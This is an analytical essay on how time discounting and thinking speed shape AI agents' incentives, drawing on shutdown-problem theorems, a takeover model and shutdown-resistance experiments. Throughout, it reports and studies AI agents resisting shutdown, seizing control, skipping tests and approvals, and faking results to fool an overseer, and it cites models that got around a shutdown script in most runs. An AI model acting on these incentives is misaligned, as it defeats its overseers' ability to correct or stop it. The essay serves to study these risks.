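Language models can predict a good deal about how time feels to people. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (Bao and Srikumar, 2026) turned five known illusions of duration into 6,684 pairs of short stories. In one pair, Emily spends an evening doing household tasks or watching a ceiling fan, and the question is which evening felt longer to her. Sixty people answered a sample of the questions, as did 14 models. On this type of story, people chose the empty period 70 percent of the time and models 84 percent. Across the whole comparison, models chose the answer that psychology predicts an average of 17 percentage points more often than people did.

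A model that has learned human illusions of time may not discount as though it had them. The stories test judgments of how long an evening seemed to a character named Emily, and neither the models nor the human readers lived through that evening. A reader can draw on memories of dull evenings, while a model has at least what people have written about them. About 39 percent of Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces mentioned psychological research or a named theory, but the model chose the predicted answer no more often in those traces than in the rest.

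The same limitation applies to the choices about money. A model that takes $31 today over $85 next week doesn't wait a week or receive any money. Its choice reflects what it learned from text and training about how people, or sensible assistants, treat calendar delays. Lukinova and Erlich's students, by contrast, had to wait through some of their delays.

It is also unclear what sitting through a delay would mean for a model. None of these studies shows that processing a token is a moment of experience. Qwen3-4B passes each token through 36 layers, so counting layers instead would give 36 times as many steps in the same time. Models also process a prompt's tokens largely in parallel but generate an answer one token at a time, and it isn't obvious that prompt and answer tokens should count equally. An experiment can avoid these questions by testing only whether a model's choices change with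 the number of tokens it processes.

### An experiment to separate the clocks

Suppose an agent collects points, which the experimenter counts only at the end. It chooses between 100 points now and a larger number after t seconds, during which it must write k tokens, for instance by copying out a list. If it weights delayed rewards by exp(−at − bk), as in the designer's formula, the later reward has to be 100·exp(at + bk) points to be worth as much as 100 points now. The experimenter first varies k with t fixed, then varies t with k fixed.

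| Wait | Discounts by the wall clock (a = 0.0001, b = 0) | Discounts by tokens (a = 0, b = 0.00006) | Discounts by both, at half those rates | Neutral about time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, 1,000 tokens | 106 | 106 | 106 | 100 |
| 10 minutes, 10,000 tokens | 106 | 182 | 139 | 100 |
| 100 minutes, 1,000 tokens | 182 | 106 | 139 | 100 |

The first row can't distinguish the first three agents, but the other two rows can. The test needs only ordinary equipment, because writing 10,000 tokens in ten minutes means generating about 17 tokens a second, and a server can stretch 1,000 tokens over any period by pausing between them.

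A model might dislike the copying itself, especially if its training penalised length, as a per-token discount does. Both options should therefore include the same copying and last equally long, with the points arriving either before or after the copying. The model also has to understand that taking the early points won't bring the next round sooner. Blanchard and Hayden suspect their monkeys didn't understand this.

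If the experimenter only describes the waits, the test becomes another questionnaire, so the agent should go through each kind of wait several times before the choices being measured, with timestamps in its messages. Given the results of Cheng's team, it might still ignore the timestamps, and an agent that hasn't registered the difference between ten minutes and a hundred would look the same as one whose choices don't depend on it. A separate task could check for this with a question whose answer depends on how much time has passed, such as whether a price the agent looked up earlier is still current. Presenting the options in both orders would reveal models that choose whichever comes first.

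The hardest part is finding a reward the agent wants. A chatbot may have no interest in points, and its choices could then be as arbitrary as some of the choices about money. An agent trained to collect points would want them, but if its training discounted rewards by the step, that discount might have set b before the experiment began. Training several copies with different discounts, including one with none, would show how much of b came from the training discount.

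## Whether impatience would make a fast mind rash

Knowing which clock an agent discounts by would help a developer predict how much it will think and test before it acts. A rash agent, one that skips information or permission worth waiting for, could avoid many mistakes by thinking longer or by testing its ideas in the world. A week of thought and a one-week physical trial take a human the same time, but at s = 1,000 a subjective week of thought takes ten minutes by the clock, while the trial lasts 19 subjective years.

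### Cheap thinking and slow testing

Suppose an emulated engineer has designed a pump that will be worth 100 units to her if it works and nothing if it doesn't. She thinks it has a 50 percent chance of working. She could improve that chance by thinking further or by testing a prototype for a week, but either would delay the pump. If she discounts at rate ρ and the delay lasts τ, both measured on the same clock, waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success from p to more than p·exp(ρτ). The table applies this rule with a discount rate of 3 percent a year.

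| Who decides | Value lost by a subjective week of thought | Chance of success it must reach | Value lost by a one-week trial | Chance of success it must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, s = 1 | 0.06% | 50.03% | 0.06% | 50.03% |
| s = 1,000, discounts by subjective time | 0.06% | 50.03% | 44% | 89% |
| s = 1,000, discounts by the wall clock | 0.00006% | 50.00003% | 0.06% | 50.03% |

A week-long trial that cut the risk of failure from 50 percent to 25 would be an easy choice for the human, but if her sped-up copy discounted by subjective time, the copy would install the pump untested. If the design already had a 57 percent chance of working, even a trial that guaranteed success would not be worth a week's wait to this copy. The copy would still spend as much subjective time thinking about the design as the human would.

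A fast mind that discounts by clock time is as willing to run tests as a human, and it thinks for longer. Suppose each subjective year of thought halves the chance that the design fails. A mind that discounts by subjective time does best to think for 3.6 subjective years, which leaves a 4 percent chance of failure, while one that discounts by clock time does best to think for 13.5, which takes under five clock days and leaves a chance of about 0.004 percent. The second mind's discount rate per subjective year is a thousandth as high, but it thinks for only ten subjective years longer because each further year removes half as much risk as the year before.

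Thought may stop helping well before that. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, a gwern.net essay, compares a fast mind to people in a cartoon chamber where a year passes for every day outside. Researchers in the chamber could waste months on a crazy approach because no outsider would tell them it was crazy, and they might have to wait a year for a document they had forgotten. A software mind is better off because it can use the internet, but at s = 1,000 a web page that loads in one second takes 17 subjective minutes.

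The essay explains the remaining limit with Amdahl's law, which states that the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole job can go. If the pump needs ten weeks of design and one week of testing, a human finishes it in eleven weeks. A mind at s = 1,000 takes just over one week, which is only about eleven times faster. Testing grows from 9 percent of the project's duration to 99 percent, so anyone who wants the pump sooner can save almost no time except by cutting the test.

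The essay also notes that an emulated mind can switch to another task while it waits, or slow itself down. Switching tasks means it gives up less by waiting, but the pump is 19 subjective years away, so a mind that discounts by subjective time still values it 44 percent less. Pausing for the week avoids this loss, so a mind that can pause safely has no reason to skip the trial, whichever clock it discounts by. It could also simulate the pump, if the simulation ran faster than a real pump and was accurate enough.

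Asking permission delays a project, as testing does, and so reduces its present value. If a supervisor takes a day to reply, the project loses 8 percent of its value to a mind at s = 1,000 that discounts by subjective time. Ten such approvals, one after another, reduce the value by 56 percent. If the supervisor replies within an hour, each approval reduces it by only 0.3 percent, so faster replies would remove most of the mind's incentive to go ahead without asking.

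Impatience also doesn't make a mind indifferent to every accident, because steep discounting mainly reduces its concern for harm that takes time to appear. Suppose a faulty pump would flood the workshop at once, and a week's trial would reveal for certain whether the pump works. Installing it now is worth 50 units minus half the loss from a flood. Testing first is worth 28 units, because the test prevents a flood but delays the gain. The subjective discounter should test if the loss from a flood would exceed about 44 units. But if a faulty pump would leak only after a clock year, the loss would have to be about 470 trillion units to justify the trial.

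### Impatience as a safeguard

A mind that neglects distant harms also neglects distant gains. This could be useful, because a common fear about powerful AI is that it will spend a long time gathering money, computers and influence, and then use them for something we don't want. Suppose an agent can have one unit of value now or a million units after a campaign lasting one clock year. At s = 1,000 and a discount rate of 3 percent per subjective year, the million is worth a ten-millionth of a unit today, so the agent would take the one unit now. At 3 percent per clock year, the million is worth 970,000 units today, so the agent would choose the campaign.

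The protection is much weaker against short campaigns. A scheme that takes a week of clock time needs to be only 1.8 times as valuable as the alternative. The agent has 19 subjective years to work on it during that week, and if every step takes place on computers, it may not have to wait for anybody.

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved a more general link between patience and the wish to stay in operation. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice early on to influence whether the button is pressed later.

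The theorem applies to agents that meet four conditions. Their preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. They are indifferent between two histories that give the same utility at every step and have the same shutdown time. Between any two options, they either prefer one or are exactly indifferent, and their preferences are transitive. They are also patient enough to accept less now for more later in at least some cases.

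The proof compares a history in which the agent keeps running with one that ends when someone presses the button. Suppose the agent prefers to keep running. Because it is patient, it would prefer a version in which it loses a little before the time of the press and gains more afterwards. By transitivity, it prefers this version to being off, so it would accept the early loss to stay on. If it prefers being off, the same steps show that it would accept an early loss to have someone press the button. If it is indifferent, both results follow.

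In the published version of *The shutdown problem*, Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. A useful agent should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. If it also doesn't mind whether it shuts down at once or after one idle step, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. An agent with a discount factor of γ per step would give up any number of facts below 101γ, which is 10 facts at γ = 0.1 and about 100 at γ = 0.99.

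Thornley doesn't recommend impatience as a remedy, because an impatient agent is also less useful. The more often an agent acts, the shorter its steps are, so an agent that cared only about the next step would seem to us to be "flailing wildly".

Because the discount applies per step, an agent's speed can also change how much it will give up to avoid being shut down. Suppose an agent has γ = 0.9999 per step and expects someone to press its shutdown button in a minute. At 10 steps a second, the minute contains 600 steps, and the loss from shutting down keeps 94 percent of its weight. If engineers retrain the agent with the same γ at 1,000 steps a second, the minute contains 60,000 steps, and the loss keeps only 0.25 percent of its weight. The faster agent would give up very little to prevent a press a minute away, though it might still give up a lot to influence one a tenth of a second away.

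In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) restates a 2023 result on shutdown by Krakovna and Kramar that also depends on patience. They considered an agent in an unfamiliar situation that can either shut down or move to states it can revisit indefinitely. For any goal that favours shutdown, swapping two of its rewards gives a goal that favours staying on, provided the agent discounts only slightly, because it must care about visits far in the future. Thorstad rejects their separate assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, arguing that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

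### What changes when the agent speeds up

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a simple model in which the effect of the clock is easy to calculate. An agent earns one unit of reward at each step, and at each step there is a probability p that humans shut it down for good. It can instead spend one step and a cost C on taking control, after which nobody can stop it. Remaining under human control is worth

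1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

and taking control is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. With p = 1 percent and γ = 0.99, these are about 50 and 99 − C, so the agent would pay up to 49 steps' worth of reward to escape the risk. If taking control cost only the step it uses, the agent would do it whenever γ was above 1/(1 + √p), or 0.91 in this example.

If engineers make the agent a thousand times faster while the humans decide about shutdown at the same rate in clock time, the risk per step falls to about 0.001 percent.

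| Agent | γ per step | Value under human control | Value of taking control, before the cost C | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 0.99 | 50 | 99 | 49 steps' reward |
| 1,000 times faster, same discount per step | 0.99 | 99.9 | 99 | nothing |
| 1,000 times faster, same discount per second | 0.99999 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 steps' reward |

After the speedup, the agent that discounts by the step no longer has a reason to take control, because shutdown is now so many steps away that removing the risk isn't worth even the one step it would take. The agent that discounts by the second still would, since 50,000 fast steps take as long as 50 of the original ones. So if engineers speed up a dangerous agent and want it to become less interested in power, discounting by subjective time is safer than discounting by clock time.

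Saklakov's numbers also depend on a takeover always succeeding. If it succeeded half the time and failure ended the agent, attempting a takeover would be worth at most 49.5 to the original agent, slightly less than the 50.25 it gets by staying under human control. The model can include concern for the humans' wishes only as a very large C.

Thorstad makes a similar point about Thornley's first theorem, which shows that agents who prefer staying on will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but drops them when told to. An agent may likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human preferences would also dislike ignoring it. If this is right, patience matters less than the third theorem suggests,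 because an agent that gains little by ignoring a request to stop has little reason to give anything up to do so.

Thornley's reply to such proposals is that nobody knows how to confirm that an agent has learned a general respect for the button. Training might teach it not to block the button, but leave it willing to build a decoy or talk people out of pressing the real one. An aversion to interfering with the button that held in training could also be too weak to hold when the agent has far more to gain. Patience makes this worse, because a patient agent will put more effort into finding ways to interfere that its training missed.

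### A one-hour half-life

The forum proposal to make a prototype safe by giving it a short discount half-life relies on the same link between patience and ambition. With a half-life of one clock hour, an agent would almost ignore a scheme that takes a clock day, but a scheme that takes ten minutes, a subjective week at s = 1,000, needs to be worth only 12 percent more than the immediate alternative. The limit is useful only if every dangerous plan takes much longer than the tasks the developers want done, and a faster agent needs a shorter half-life to keep the limit effective.

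One reader thought such a limit was acceptable for early prototypes but asked whether it was what the developers wanted for the future. The reader said that caring mostly about the near term matched how it feels to be an agent, but not what the reader believed on reflection. An agent with a one-hour half-life would be a poor choice for looking after a reservoir, because it would give almost no weight to next week's drought.

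Impatience might also make a bad agent easier to catch. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020) models a principal who watches an agent's results to decide whether to keep dealing with him, while a bad agent can make his results look good at some loss to himself. A more patient principal minds waiting for more information less. A more patient agent cares more about keeping the relationship and less about what he loses by faking. If both become extremely patient at comparable rates, the effect of the agent's patience outweighs that of the principal's, and she ends up as though she had received no information.

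If an agent runs a thousand times faster than its human overseer and both discount at 3 percent in their own subjective time, the overseer is a thousand times more patient by the wall clock. She can keep watching long after the agent has lost interest in pretending. If the agent discounts by the wall clock instead, the two are equally patient and she loses that advantage. The model describes a continuing relationship, and the agent's costs might also fall with speed, so this is only a reason to expect agents that discount steeply to reveal themselves sooner.

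Designers could instead make an agent indifferent to how long it runs without making it impatient. Thorstad describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins on a grid and to show no preference between shorter and longer games. In one of his examples, a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent moves onto a button. An ordinary agent presses the button because it can then reach more coins, while an agent with no preference about length presses it half the time, and would even if the longer game offered a thousand coins.

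Thorstad objects that the neutral agent can lose arbitrarily many coins this way. But with two possible lengths, it loses less than half of what it could have collected, because it still plays the longer game half the time. A steep discounter might never play it. Within a game of a given length, the neutral agent can wait for a larger pile of coins, so it has no general reason to skip tests. Its weakness is that it won't choose to run for longer when the extra time would help us.

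### Haste without discounting

A mind can hurry even if it doesn't discount the future. Suppose two emulated engineers compete for a contract worth 100 units, which goes to whoever first delivers a working pump. Each has one design. An untested pump has a 60 percent chance of working and a tested one 95 percent, but testing takes a week. If both deliver working pumps at the same time, a coin toss decides who wins.

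| | The rival tests | The rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| She tests | 50 | 38 |
| She skips the test | 60 | 42 |

The numbers are her expected winnings. She and her rival each do better by skipping the test, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it and expect 42 each, although they would have expected 50 each if both had tested. Neither is impatient, since a patient mind alone in the market would have tested to get a 95 percent chance of 100 units instead of a 60 percent chance.

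*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* argues that extra subjective time is worth most in contests like this, where time is short and the winner takes everything. Its examples include hedge funds and software companies. But a fast mind needs to hurry only if its rivals are fast too. Against a human who needs three months to design a pump, an engineer at s = 1,000 can run a week's trial several times and still win easily.

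Competition also discourages asking permission. As tools get faster, a team of humans and machines spends almost all its time waiting for the humans, and the same essay predicts that time pressure will push people out of such teams once machines can do their work. A company could therefore lose a market by keeping a one-day approval step that its competitor had dropped, even if everyone involved was patient.

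Fear of being switched off or replaced can have a similar effect. Suppose a mind that doesn't discount believes there is a 10 percent chance each week that its operators will replace it, and that its project will fail if they do. A week-long trial is then worth running only if it raises the chance of success from 50 percent to at least about 56 percent, however fast the mind thinks. A known replacement date doesn't have this effect if the trial ends before it. A mind that will be replaced in eight days can still run a seven-day trial, though not a nine-day one.

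Saklakov argues that when an agent loses nothing by seizing control, mutual fear makes peace unstable. Humans who understand its incentives will want to shut it down first, and an agent that expects this has a reason to act before they do. The argument assumes that both sides are rational, know each other's incentives, and can strike equally quickly. But at s = 1,000, the minute a human needs to reach the switch lasts 17 subjective hours, so a fast mind that can see the human coming may be able to wait and respond. The humans don't have that extra time, so they may feel more pressure to act early.

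Experiments on language models offer only weak evidence that the models have anything like this fear. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Thorstad points out that the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. In a follow-up on three leading models, researchers at Google DeepMind told them they were to shut down because a more capable system would replace them, and the resistance disappeared. If those models had been rushing to avoid replacement, that explanation should have made them resist more.

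### Neglecting slow projects

Subjective discounting can also keep a mind from ever starting something that takes too long. A five-year drug trial lasts 5,000 subjective years at s = 1,000. At 3 percent per subjective year, a cure at the end has a weight of exp(−150), so a mind that discounted this way and had to wait for the cure itself would never start the trial. A commenter on Cannell's essay objected that an AI without the patience for processes much slower than its thought would be of limited use to us.

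The mind can still have a reason to start the trial if it can sell its share in the cure, because a slower investor would pay now for profits due in five years. This works for a medicine with a market price, but not for the oak wood that the forester wants for its own sake.

Colonising other stars is an even slower project, and Cannell thought fast civilisations would forgo it in favour of better computers. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 40 years to reach a star four light years away, which is 40 million subjective years at s = 1,000,000. A civilisation that discounted at 3 percent per subjective year would give the colony almost no weight. One that discounted at the same rate per wall-clock year would give it a weight of 0.30, and would launch the ship if it expected the colony to be worth more than 3.3 times the ship's cost.

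The argument from opportunity cost depends on speed less than it first appears to. If money invested in computers doubles every two clock years, it grows about a millionfold in the 40 years before the ship arrives. This is a strong reason to stay at home, but it is equally strong at s = 1 and s = 1,000,000, because both investments grow in clock time. Cannell accepted this in the comments, writing that fast thinking slows the subjective return on computer hardware as much as the return on space travel. Speed could still change the decision if the civilisation discounted by subjective time or if thinking faster gave it more valuable uses for the materials.

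Investment in computers can't keep doubling forever, however. One reader pointed out that physics limits how much information fits into a small space, and that a civilisation unwilling to collect material elsewhere would reach a limit sooner. Another gave safety as a reason to leave, since an exploding star would destroy even a computer built around a sun, but not distant colonies. Travellers could also avoid the wait by pausing themselves for the 40 years. Similarly, a reader who imagined getting bored as a bullet crossed the room said he would go to sleep for a few milliseconds.

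The most persuasive reply is that expansion needs only one group to want it. If a thousand independent groups each had a 1 percent chance of wanting to colonise another star, the chance that none would do so is about 1 in 23,000. The groups that stayed behind could be the great majority at first and still end up with a tiny share of the settled stars. Cannell's prediction would therefore have to hold for nearly every group, which is harder to believe because he also expects fast civilisations to split into many separate cultures.

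The calculation assumes that the groups decide independently. One dominant power could stop the others from leaving. A thousand groups made up of copies of one mind might also share the same discount rate and clock, and then they might all stay at home.
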